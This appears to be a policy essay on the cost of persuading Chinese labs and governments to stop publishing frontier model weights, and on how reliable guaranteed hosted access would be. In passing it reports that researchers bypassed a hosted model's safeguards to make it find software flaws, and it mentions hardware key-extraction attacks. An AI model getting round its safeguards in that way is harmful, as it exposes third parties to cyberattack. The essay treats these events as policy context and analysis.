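A firm that has kept its weights closed may still publish them later. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's best-known advocates of closed models until the firm published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Competition from free models had made it harder for Baidu to keep its own closed.

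Some firms that normally publish their weights have recently been slower to do so. When DeepSeek released its newest V4 Pro model in August 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who tests new models, found it available only through an API and couldn't confirm whether the weights would follow. In late November, Willison could use Z.ai's GLM-5.4 only by buying the firm's coding subscription. Z.ai says it will publish the weights after working to make the model safer. Safety may well be the whole reason for the delay, but the delay also gives Z.ai a period in which nobody else can host the model. If that period is profitable, a payer might be able to extend it fairly cheaply.

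### A rough price for Z.ai

Suppose a government asks Z.ai to withhold the weights of its next flagship model for six months while still selling hosted access. If hosted revenue stays at $1.6 billion a year and a quarter of it is gross profit, Z.ai would make $200 million in gross profit from hosting during the deal. Z.ai spent about $317 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, which gives a rough scale for the value of recruits and outside help. That spending doesn't directly affect the calculation, because Z.ai would pay for the research either way.

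The percentages below are guesses, chosen to cover a wide range.

| Effect of staying closed for six months | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted profit lost during the deal | 5%: $10m | 20%: $40m | 50%: $100m |
| Hosted profit lost afterwards because customers have left | None | 20% for one year: $80m | 50% for two years: $400m |
| Cost of replacing publicity, recruits and outside help, as a share of six months' research spending | 2%: $6m | 5%: $16m | 20%: $63m |
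| Extra hosted profit because nobody else can host the model | 10%: −$20m | 5%: −$10m | None |
| **Reservation price** | **About zero** | **$126m** | **$563m** |

In the low case, Z.ai would be slightly better off staying closed even without a payment. Most of the difference between the middle and high cases comes from customers who would leave and not return, and there is hardly any evidence on how many would do so. The estimate leaves out on-premise sales, which are now small and might grow if customers couldn't download the model.

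It also assumes that Z.ai stops growing, which is unlikely. Its annualized hosted revenue rose from $1 billion in early July to $1.6 billion in August. If hosted profit were four times as high throughout, the middle estimate would be about $460 million and the high one about $2.1 billion.

Z.ai's managers might instead use the share price to estimate what they would lose by withholding a model's weights. At the end of August the stock market valued the company at HK$556 billion, or about $71 billion. If investors thought that withholding the weights of one flagship model would reduce the firm's long-term value by 1%, the loss would be $710 million; at 5%, it would be almost $3.6 billion. The share price matters to Z.ai because its gross profit covers only a small part of its research costs and it raised about $4 billion by selling shares in July. These figures are very rough, and a 1% effect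 would be impossible to detect because the shares had lost some 60% of their value since June.

A few hundred million dollars for six months therefore seems a sensible starting point, though Z.ai could plausibly ask for more than $1 billion. The price would be lower if Moonshot and other open developers signed at the same time, since Z.ai's customers would have no newer open model to switch to. But Z.ai would also be more tempted to break such an agreement and publish alone.

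### Why followers gain more than leaders

A firm with the best model can charge for it because customers can't get anything as good elsewhere. If it publishes the weights, other companies can host and sell the same model. A firm in fifth place has few customers to lose, and publishing may be its only way to get noticed.

Let H be the annual profit a firm could make from hosting its model if the weights stayed closed, c the share of that profit it would lose to other hosts by publishing, and G what publishing would add through new customers, trust and fame. Its reservation price for a year of closure is then

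R = G − c × H

Suppose that by publishing, each firm gains $200 million (G) but loses 10% of its hosted profit (c). A follower with $100 million of hosted profit loses $10 million by publishing, so it would want $190 million to stay closed. A leader with $5 billion of hosted profit loses $500 million and would be $300 million worse off, so it needs no payment. A firm with $2 billion of hosted profit would break even. In practice the gap between leader and follower is probably larger, because a leader is already famous and gains less from publicity.

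Z.ai's history fits this pattern. In 2024 its hosted business made a gross profit of only RMB 1.6 million, about $240,000, so it had little to lose by publishing. At August's rate, that profit would be about $400 million a year. If publishing let other hosts take a tenth of it, Z.ai would lose $40 million a year. As its hosted business grows, its reservation price for withholding weights could fall, although each customer it lost by withholding them would be worth more.

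Falling further behind raises a firm's price only up to a point. A model worse than existing open ones attracts little attention, so G is small. The gain is probably greatest for firms such as Moonshot that lead the open developers but trail the closed ones. Their releases also matter most to a payer.

### Firms that publish out of conviction

Some people in these firms believe that open release is right, which the formula doesn't capture. The AI Frontiers essay argues that keeping the best models closed would leave everyone renting essential technology from a few companies. An executive who agrees would see being paid to keep weights closed as being paid to do harm. Z.ai similarly told investors that if a few hold the strongest spear, everyone should have the best shield.

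DeepSeek may be a firm of this kind. China Money Network puts its value at around $74 billion, slightly more than Z.ai's, yet its revenue is a small fraction of Z.ai's. That could be because its founder cares more about research than sales, or because he expects to make money later.

Statements of principle are weak evidence because a firm gives up nothing by making them. Meta argued for open release for years, then became less sure about releasing its best models, citing "novel safety concerns". A better test is whether a firm keeps publishing once it could earn much more by withholding its weights. Few firms have faced that test, because until recently most open developers had little revenue from hosting their models to give up.

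Researchers' belief in publishing weights can raise the price of stopping a release even when managers don't share it. If Alibaba's researchers want to publish and its managers accept money not to, some researchers may leave for a firm that publishes. Cheung and Wang suggest that the dispute over Qwen may have contributed to the departure of the cloud division's chief technology officer. Outside shareholders, however, may make it harder for a firm to refuse a good offer on principle. Z.ai is already listed, Moonshot has filed to list, and LatePost reports that many expect DeepSeek to follow in 2027. Non-profit laboratories have no shareholders and might turn down any sum, but few can afford to train a frontier model.

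## What does a state gain from open release?

A government can gain from open release even when the firm that publishes the weights earns little from it. It may want independence from foreign suppliers, influence over countries that use its models, prestige, a market for its own chips, or relief from other countries' export controls. A firm's reservation price doesn't include these benefits, so a payer could agree terms with Moonshot and the Chinese government could still block the deal.

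China is the main case because its firms publish the strongest open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop them from doing so. One agreement with the government could therefore cover Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba together, and no single firm could block the deal to get more money for itself. The government would also know about this advantage and could charge for it.

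### Holding weights and publishing them

A country that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, can't inspect the model and may lose access at any moment. Two Chinese legal scholars, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, argue in work summarised by Cheung and Wang that a closed model from a domestic firm removes only the first two problems, because the firm could still end the service. Ministries, banks and the army need the weights to run a model offline and train it further on classified data.

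This is a good argument for holding weights, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to publish them. A ministry with a private copy can run the model whether or not the public can download it. The Chinese government could buy copies from its firms or require them to hand copies over. Z.ai was already installing models on customers' own machines in 2024, when its best model was still closed.

If a deal forbids only publication and lets China keep its own copies of the weights, Beijing's desire for independence from foreign models should add little to the price it demands. Thieves could still steal those copies. If a deal did take the weights away from Chinese ministries, it would be hard to compensate them. Hosted access to an American model would create the dependence they want to avoid, and cash is no use to a ministry that can't buy a model it trusts. Chips would help more, because those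 already delivered keep working after the seller stops supplying new ones.

### Influence and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads in 2025, and Cheung and Wang report quick uptake in Africa and Latin America. Zhang expects countries that receive good models as a public good to naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. He thinks this will work better than exporting the rules alone.

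There is a reason to doubt that prediction. A country that has downloaded Qwen can alter it, ignore Chinese standards and still keep the model. Open release may create goodwill, as Webster suggests, but Beijing cannot withdraw the model afterwards. Hosted access would give Beijing more power over users, though fewer users would accept it.

In July 2026, 29 countries signed up as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It will be based there, and its stated aim is to close the AI gap between rich and developing countries. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up more than a decade ago to lend to developing countries before Washington proposed an alternative. A development bank has to arrange finance for each project, whereas the new organisation's main benefit is access to models that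 its members can already download.

Any Western offer of model access to these countries has to compete with free Chinese models. The United States might offer a country hosted access to a closed model in return for supporting an agreement to keep frontier weights closed. But the country can already download a Chinese model for free, and nobody can take it back. The American offer is therefore worth only the difference in quality, about two to seven months of progress, minus something for the risk that Washington later ends the service. The offer would look better if Chinese firms stopped publishing, but the country would then lose its supply of new free models.

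Beijing could also keep its influence by sharing weights privately with members. In its draft export rules, discussed below, it promises them easier access to the technology they need for training and joint projects. For a payer, private sharing might be little better than open release, because any member's copy could be stolen. If 29 governments each held a copy with a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 44%.

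A payer could replace some of the influence by financing Chinese-run hosted access for the same countries. China would keep its users and gain the power to cut them off. But the United States would be paying to extend Chinese influence, which Congress is unlikely to support, and Chinese firms would need many more chips to serve everyone.

### Prestige

DeepSeek's success in early 2025 showed that China was closer to the frontier than most of the world had thought. Webster suspects that it surprised many Chinese officials too. He adds that American companies keep even their older models closed, while China appears to share its best models with everyone.

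Some of this prestige comes from building a good model, and China would keep that part if its firms only hosted their models. The rest comes from generosity and is hard to replace with cash, because a government that publicly accepted money to stop sharing would look as though its generosity had been for sale. It could more easily accept a joint commitment in which China and the United States held back their most dangerous models as equals. In September 2026 the two countries set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026), which gives them somewhere to discuss such a commitment.

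The leading American firms already keep their best models closed for commercial reasons. They would give up almost nothing by promising to continue, so the Chinese government would probably ask for something more.

### Chips and export controls

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% as much compute as the United States and was about two years behind as a result. Cheung and Wang also cite AI spending in 2025, which was at least $350 billion for the four largest American technology companies and less than $40 billion for their Chinese counterparts combined. American export controls on advanced chips make it harder for China to catch up.

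Open release eases China's chip shortage in two ways. Developers abroad improve the models for free, and users abroad run them on their own or rented chips, which leaves more chips in China for training. Webster points out that Chinese firms struggle to serve customers while also training their next models. Moonshot, for example, stopped taking subscribers to Kimi K3.

Compute could replace this gain, because with enough chips Chinese firms could serve foreign customers themselves and earn more than they do from free downloads. However, they could also use the chips to train stronger models. A seller could instead offer computing time in data centres outside China, but Beijing would again depend on a supplier that could cut it off.

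China also wants a market for its own chips. When a firm publishes its weights, every Chinese chipmaker can adapt its products to run the model well. Liang believes that Chinese products are quickly eroding the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA, the software most AI developers use to program its chips. But Chinese chips are still in limited supply, and it takes four from Huawei to match one from Nvidia.

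But chipmakers could get the weights without an open release. Moonshot could give them to Huawei under a contract, for example, so the largest chipmakers would lose very little. Smaller ones might find it harder to get a copy, and foreign users would have less reason to try Chinese chips with Chinese models. These losses seem modest, and a payment could cover them.

Paying in American chips would meet China's need for compute but take customers from Huawei, so Beijing might value $1 billion of Nvidia chips less than Moonshot would. A payer that asks only the firms what they want could overestimate how attractive its offer is to their government.

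### Would Beijing restrict releases without payment?

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including some that were still unreleased. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* dates the start of the talks to June and describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The officials had not decided anything. According to Cheung and Wang, the officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

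Some Chinese scholars wanted firm limits on publication. At a May meeting held by a division of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would register ordinary open models, submit frontier models to a security assessment and export controls, and in principle keep closed any models that affect national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon or find flaws in computer systems. Huang's rule would probably have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.

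The government's own proposal was much milder. On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's list of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports an explanation by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, that the draft would restrict large models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with more than 2 trillion parameters, or with abilities among the world's top ten. The draft would also restrict the export of models of any size trained on what the state classes as "important data", and ban the export of those trained on "core data".

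The table shows how the rules would treat different ways of taking a restricted model abroad. It is based on the commerce ministry's answers to questions, which Xie and Huang (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

| What the firm does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Outside the controls |
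| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Covered, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs the model locally abroad in other cases | Covered |
| Publishes new weights | Automatic licence, with approval more or less on filing |
| Uses technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

A new open release would therefore need a licence, but the firm could expect to get one almost immediately, and the controls would no longer apply after publication. So a Chinese firm installing a restricted model on one foreign customer's computers could face a fuller review than a firm that gave the same model to everyone. The previous section suggested that contracts for Amazon or Microsoft to host a Kimi model might be a cheap substitute for publication, but under these rules they could take longer to arrange than publication itself.

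The draft is least clear about hacking ability. According to Xie and Huang, it would ban the export of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. A strong general-purpose model can do both. If officials decided that such a model fell under the ban, its developer presumably couldn't use the automatic licence. The ban could stop many frontier releases or none, depending on how broadly officials read it.

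The public could comment on the draft until November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December, but temporary rules took effect with the draft. The commerce ministry's official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), requires firms to register before they export any of the listed technologies, including by licensing Chinese technology for use abroad. Within a week, according to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and the Chinese developer MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish models and license them overseas.

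Moonshot then published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model in the three-trillion-parameter class, well above the draft's threshold. So far, the new rules haven't stopped Chinese firms from publishing very large models.

### Two readings of Beijing's intentions

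On one reading, China has chosen openness and will stick to it. Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing in his speech to the July conference, and the October draft was less strict than the summer talks had suggested. The change covered chips as well as weights. The Trivium China Podcast discussed a Financial Times report that officials had considered stopping foreign factories from making chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. The draft instead offers automatic licences to Chinese firms that have chips made abroad.

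Some people in the industry also think that publication does China little harm. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the compute to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has the compute, already has better models. This argument is only partly convincing, because an attacker can rent computers for a few days, and AISI's long simulated attack was cheap to run with the smaller GLM-5.2.

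The other reading is that Beijing tolerates open release only while its benefits exceed the danger to China. Webster notes that the second of the four AI principles in Xi's speech, right after openness, was about security and control. Xi's phrase for open source also goes back to a 2017 plan, which predates the debate over language models. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

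He doubts that fear of dissidents would change China's mind, since officials already watch the platforms people would have to use to organise, and running the most capable models can require millions of dollars of hardware. He finds a cyberattack on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. Mark Witzke, a scholar at the University of California San Diego, similarly told the South China Morning Post (Shen, 2026) that as open models approach the abilities of Mythos, China may decide, as the United States did, that they are too dangerous to release.

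The evidence since October favours the first reading for now, but licensing would make it easier for Beijing to change course. Officials would know who planned to publish what, and could start refusing licences for the most capable models. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes a researcher who describes the draft as tiered management that bans exports of "core" large models and restricts exports of "important" ones. Chen proposed a similar structure in May, although the draft treats open releases far more leniently.

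A payer gains nothing by buying restraint that Beijing would have imposed anyway. Suppose the payer would save $4 billion if Chinese firms kept their weights closed, and there is a 50% chance that Beijing will order this without being paid. Even a deal certain to work would then be worth at most $2 billion. The offer might also persuade Beijing to postpone a restriction it would otherwise have adopted for free. Good evidence that a model could break into Chinese hospitals or power stations might do more to lower Beijing's price than a larger offer, and would cost much less.

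### Countries that build on other people's models

Most governments can't be holdouts because nobody in their country can train a frontier model, but they still have a stake in open release. China can hold weights without publishing them, while a country with no strong developer of its own usually gets its copy from weights someone else has published.

India and South Korea are trying to reduce this dependence. In 2024, India's cabinet approved about 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) for the five-year IndiaAI Mission, which has to cover shared computing, datasets and start-ups as well as Indian models. That is less than 1% of what the four largest American companies spent on AI in 2025. South Korea pledged about 530 billion won (about $390 million) in 2025 to five teams building national models, and several of the teams have published weights.

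With these budgets, neither country is likely to publish the world's most dangerous model soon, so a payer has no reason to stop their releases. An agreement could exempt both countries by covering only models above some level of ability. They might still oppose it, because their own developers can build on stronger models released abroad.

*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It finds that countries seeking "AI sovereignty" mostly accept that they can't build everything themselves. They want enough control to act in their own interests, and will probably combine guaranteed access to foreign models with domestic models, some of which will be modified versions of foreign open models. The domestic projects tend to aim for cheap models that work well in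 local languages, but many lack clear funding or expertise.

Cyberattacks and biological weapons, the dangers that would motivate a payer, seem remote to these countries. Their debates focus more on dependence, market concentration and losing value to foreign companies. The American order that withdrew Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 drew attention to dangerous abilities, but foreign governments were more alarmed that Washington could switch a model off. They could see an agreement to end frontier open releases as a plan to preserve that power.

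A payer could offer states guaranteed access to frontier models in return for commitments on safety and security. The offer needn't cover every use, since ordinary open models may be good enough for most public services. The Stanford programme thinks such a bargain would work best with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. A poorer country without such assets would have little to bargain with, even if it relied on open models more than India or Brazil does.

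## How far can a promise of access to closed models be trusted?

Guaranteed hosted access may be the cheapest inducement to provide, since a developer that already serves millions of people can add another country for little more than the cost of computing. Its weakness is that it can be revoked. In June 2026, customers everywhere lost access to two of the world's most capable hosted models within hours.

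### Who can cut off access

A developer can withdraw access by changing its terms. In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers in China that it would block their requests from July 9. It had never officially served China, but many developers there had found ways to use its models. Microsoft, which sold the same models through its own cloud, said its Chinese customers could carry on. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company majority-owned by firms based in China or another country it doesn't serve, wherever the company operates, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore lost access too.

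Many customers reach a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and these cloud companies can also cut them off. The three hold about 70% of the European cloud market, according to the Centre for European Reform. Sanctions can force them to suspend a customer. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner, though India and the United States had not. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

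Access can also get worse without ending. A supplier can raise the price, retire the model or make it refuse more requests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT, then brought GPT-4o back for paying users after they complained. A supplier could do any of this and still claim to have kept a promise of "access", so a useful guarantee has to specify price, quality and notice of changes.

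### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They were the same model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected defenders. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it would disable both models for all customers. Its other models remained available.

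Anthropic shut out Americans as well because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Customers who had bought access through Amazon's cloud division also lost it. The division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a rival explanation, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission. Foreign customers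 had no way to tell which explanation was true or what would end the suspension.

On June 26 the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after almost 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported.

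Foreign defenders waited longer than American ones. Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries, including health, power and water providers, had access to Mythos, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). On June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its wider group of domestic and international partners.

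Fable 5 was also slightly different when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique over 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Those requests went to the older Opus 4.8, and users were notified each time. Subscribers could use Fable 5 within their normal plans only until July 7, after which they needed separate usage credits.

The order also departed from a long-standing reading of export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that remote use of software wasn't an export unless someone transferred the technology or source code. Companies still relied on that advice, and Congress was considering a bill to control remote access. A foreign government whose lawyers checked the rules on June 11 would therefore have found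 little reason for concern. In its June letter, the department nonetheless treated access to a hosted model as an export, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department often sends private letters of this kind about chips, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

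### Delayed models and a close ally

Later that month the government intervened before a launch for the first time, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Existing services continued, but customers elsewhere had to wait for the new model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* promised general release within weeks and objected to making such a process permanent, partly because it keeps the best tools from "global partners who need them".

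Britain had a similar experience in late September, when the White House asked developers to stop giving new models to Britain's AISI before release, saying that American officials should test American models first. Anthropic then limited AISI's access to Mythos 5.1, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. Washington had reversed the request by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). If a close ally with one of the world's best testing teams can lose access for a few weeks, a country with worse relations with Washington should expect less reliable access.

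Governments also can't read the rules that now apply. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it. One unknown, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, is whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

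### How other governments reacted

The G7 leaders met in France three days after the order and discussed giving "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said the technology should be available to all countries but that Europe also had to catch up, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Later in June the EU's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign an agreement on AI supply chains. His main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, and he came home without even an informal promise, according to Reiners's *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (2026).

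Reiners thinks the fears are overblown. He sees the order as a hasty response to a security scare, made with the only tool officials had, and argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without hurting its own most profitable companies. This is a fair point about motive, but a hospital can lose access to a model even if nobody intended to cut it off, so a recipient should include such mistakes in its estimate of the risk.

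The harm to American companies gave allies some protection. Anthropic couldn't shut out foreigners without shutting out Americans, so Americans also pressed for Fable 5 to be restored. If developers learn to verify nationality, or the government keeps a list of approved partners, a future order could affect foreigners alone and last much longer. A "trusted partner" scheme could therefore make access easier to withdraw as well as easier to obtain.

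Europe had begun to reduce its dependence before the order. The European Commission proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act on June 3, nine days earlier. The act would make member states assess the risk that a foreign government could disrupt cloud services their public sectors use. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* says the order reinforced the view of America as unreliable. ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall* argues that steering sensitive public work away from American suppliers could deprive Europe of the best AI where it matters most. Others may turn to Chinese models, a danger that War on the Rocks sees in every unpredictable pause. That would undermine efforts to discourage open release, because it would add to the demand for downloadable weights.

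### What a yearly risk does to a ten-year promise

Suppose a country values access to the best American models at $100 million a year, and a payer guarantees it for ten years. With no risk, and ignoring interest, the guarantee is worth $1 billion. Now suppose that at the start of each year there is a chance p that someone ends the access for good. The expected value is

$100 million × [(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)¹⁰]

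| Yearly chance of permanent cut-off | Chance that access lasts ten years | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | $896m |
| 5% | 60% | $762m |
| 10% | 35% | $586m |
| 20% | 11% | $357m |

If the chance of a cut-off is 10% a year, the payer would have to promise access worth $1.7 billion to match $1 billion in cash. Dennis and colleagues warned that losing access could leave the recipient more vulnerable than before, which would lower the guarantee's value further. If a cut-off would cost the recipient another $300 million, a guarantee of $1 billion in access is worth $391 million.

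Short interruptions would cost much less if every day of access were equally valuable. Losing access for 19 days, as Fable 5's users did, would then cost this country about $5 million. But a government may need a model most during a war or a major cyberattack, when its supplier is also most likely to keep its computing power for itself.

No one knows the right value of p, and it differs between countries. The main American developers already refuse to serve China, so a promise of access would have to reverse those policies and then survive later presidents and Congresses. The promise would also be worth less to China than to most countries, because Chinese firms have their own models that are only a few months behind the American ones.

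Unlike an ordinary customer, a holdout can retaliate by publishing its next model. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance argues that where countries don't trust American assurances, mutual leverage matters more. It warns that such leverage may work only once before suppliers find a way around it. A threat to publish would last as long as the holdout could train a model worth worrying about.

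### Making the promise firmer

A treaty would be harder for a later president to ignore than a letter from a cabinet secretary, and it could send disputes to arbitrators. But trade treaties usually let a state set aside its obligations to protect its essential security, and the June order rested on national security. In December 2022 panels at the World Trade Organization rejected America's security defence of its steel tariffs, but the American government refused to remove the tariffs. Arbitration can also take years, by which time the model in dispute is obsolete.

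The payer could instead deposit money with a neutral bank, which would automatically pay the recipient if access stopped for more than, say, 30 days. At a 10% yearly risk of a cutoff, a $500 million deposit would raise the expected value of the guarantee from $586 million to $912 million. The deposit wouldn't stop a government that believed itself in danger from cutting off access, but the recipient would at least have money to buy a replacement.

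Using several suppliers helps little if one event can stop them all. Suppose there is an 8% chance each year that Washington cuts off a country's access to every American model and, if it doesn't, a 2% chance that any given developer independently cuts off access to its own. A country with one American supplier has a 9.8% chance of losing access, and adding a second reduces that only to 8.0%. Adding a French or Chinese supplier would give more protection, though its model would probably be weaker.

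A recipient that pays in advance can reserve computing capacity at a fixed price, so the supplier can't favour other customers when chips run short. The contract could also promise access to each successor model and set a minimum score on tests that the recipient keeps secret and reruns every month, which would show whether the supplier had quietly made the model worse. A government order restricting exports would still override all these terms.

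The payer can make its promise more credible by putting the model in the recipient's own country. Google has sold Gemini this way since 2025, on machines that customers can run in their own data centres without an internet connection. A supplier can protect the weights by encrypting them and using chips that decrypt them only internally, so the data centre's owners never see a readable copy. A key server sends the decryption key after checking that the chip is running approved software.

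Whether this makes access harder to revoke depends on the keys. If they expire every month and come from a server in America, the US government can still end the service within a month. If they never expire, it can't, but the host has unlimited time to attack hardware in its possession. TEE.fail, a paper published in October 2025, described an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors designed to protect data from the machine's owner. The equipment cost under $1,000, and a national intelligence agency could spend far more.

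A local copy also becomes outdated. Suppose it is worth $50 million in the first year after a cut-off, with that value halving each year. It would then be worth less than $100 million in total after a cut-off, and would add at most $65 million to the expected value at a 10% yearly risk of a cut-off. The copy is mainly useful for giving ministries time to move to something else.

Escrow would leave a copy of the weights with a neutral party, which would release it if the supplier broke its promise. Businesses already do this with the source code of software they depend on, in case the vendor goes bankrupt. The supplier could split the decryption key among five trustees in different countries and require three to agree, so that no single government could block or force a release. But sending the weights abroad would need the US government's permission, the supplier would have to deposit every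 new model, and the recipient would need enough chips to run it.

| Arrangement | Who can still end access | What remains afterwards | Added risk of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting abroad, with a treaty and deposit | Developer, cloud company or supplier's government | Money | None |
| Several suppliers | A government with power over all of them | Any supplier outside its reach | None |
| Local hardware, expiring keys | Whoever issues the keys | Nothing once the keys expire | The recipient holds an encrypted copy |
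| Local hardware, permanent keys | Nobody, for the current model | An ageing model | The recipient can attack the hardware indefinitely |
| Escrow | Trustees, by refusing to release | An ageing model, if they agree | Another copy to guard, which the recipient may later hold |

The harder access is to revoke, the closer it comes to handing over the weights. If a stolen model would do $10 billion of harm and each new copy has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, each copy adds $200 million a year in expected harm, while the access in the example is worth only $100 million. Escrowing only models that open ones have already matched would avoid most of the danger, but the recipient could then download an equally good model for free.

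For most recipients, the sensible guarantee is probably hosted access backed by a deposit, with local copies only of models whose theft would do little harm. Washington could still break this promise, at the known price of losing the deposit.

### The uranium fuel bank

Governments have tried a supply guarantee for another dangerous technology. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so many governments would prefer countries to buy reactor fuel rather than make it. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett towards a fuel reserve run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), provided governments contributed another $100 million. The United States gave about half of that, and the EU, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway gave most of the rest. The $150 million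 was meant to cover the fuel and 20 years of running costs.

The IAEA's board approved the fuel bank in December 2010, and Kazakhstan agreed to host it at a metals plant in Oskemen. The fuel arrived in late 2019. The bank can hold 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA also needed agreements with Russia and China to move fuel across their territory.

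A country can buy from the IAEA's fuel bank if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it can't get fuel from the market or another government. It must accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material and have no unresolved problems with the inspectors, but it doesn't have to give up enrichment. It pays the market price in advance, and the IAEA uses the money to restock. The agency's director general decides whether a request qualifies, so no supplier state has a veto.

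No country is known to have used the bank. It may still have been useful, since the commercial market has kept working and insurance can have value without a claim. But there is little sign that it changed the plans of any country that wanted to enrich uranium. Brazil, Argentina and South Africa abstained when the board voted, and several developing countries feared that fuel guarantees would become a reason to restrict their right to enrich.

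Iran had a more specific grievance. In the 1970s it lent $1 billion to Eurodif, a French-led enrichment venture, and took an indirect stake in it, but received no enriched uranium after the 1979 revolution. Russia began delivering fuel for Iran's Bushehr power station in 2007, but Iran kept enriching uranium. It wanted independence and status as well as fuel, and many governments believed it also wanted the option of building a bomb. The United Arab Emirates did renounce enrichment before the bank existed, but it got nuclear cooperation in return, under a 2009 agreement with the United States.

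Banking uranium was easier than banking frontier models would be. Uranium keeps for decades, so a country can store several years' supply, and nobody can make a bomb from reactor fuel without enriching it further. A model bank would need new models every few months, and a thief could use the weights as they are. It would mainly attract countries that need a reliable model and can't build one. The likely holdouts already have the means to build their own, as did the countries that wanted to enrich uranium.

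## Did the AI Diffusion Rule trade chips for control of weights?

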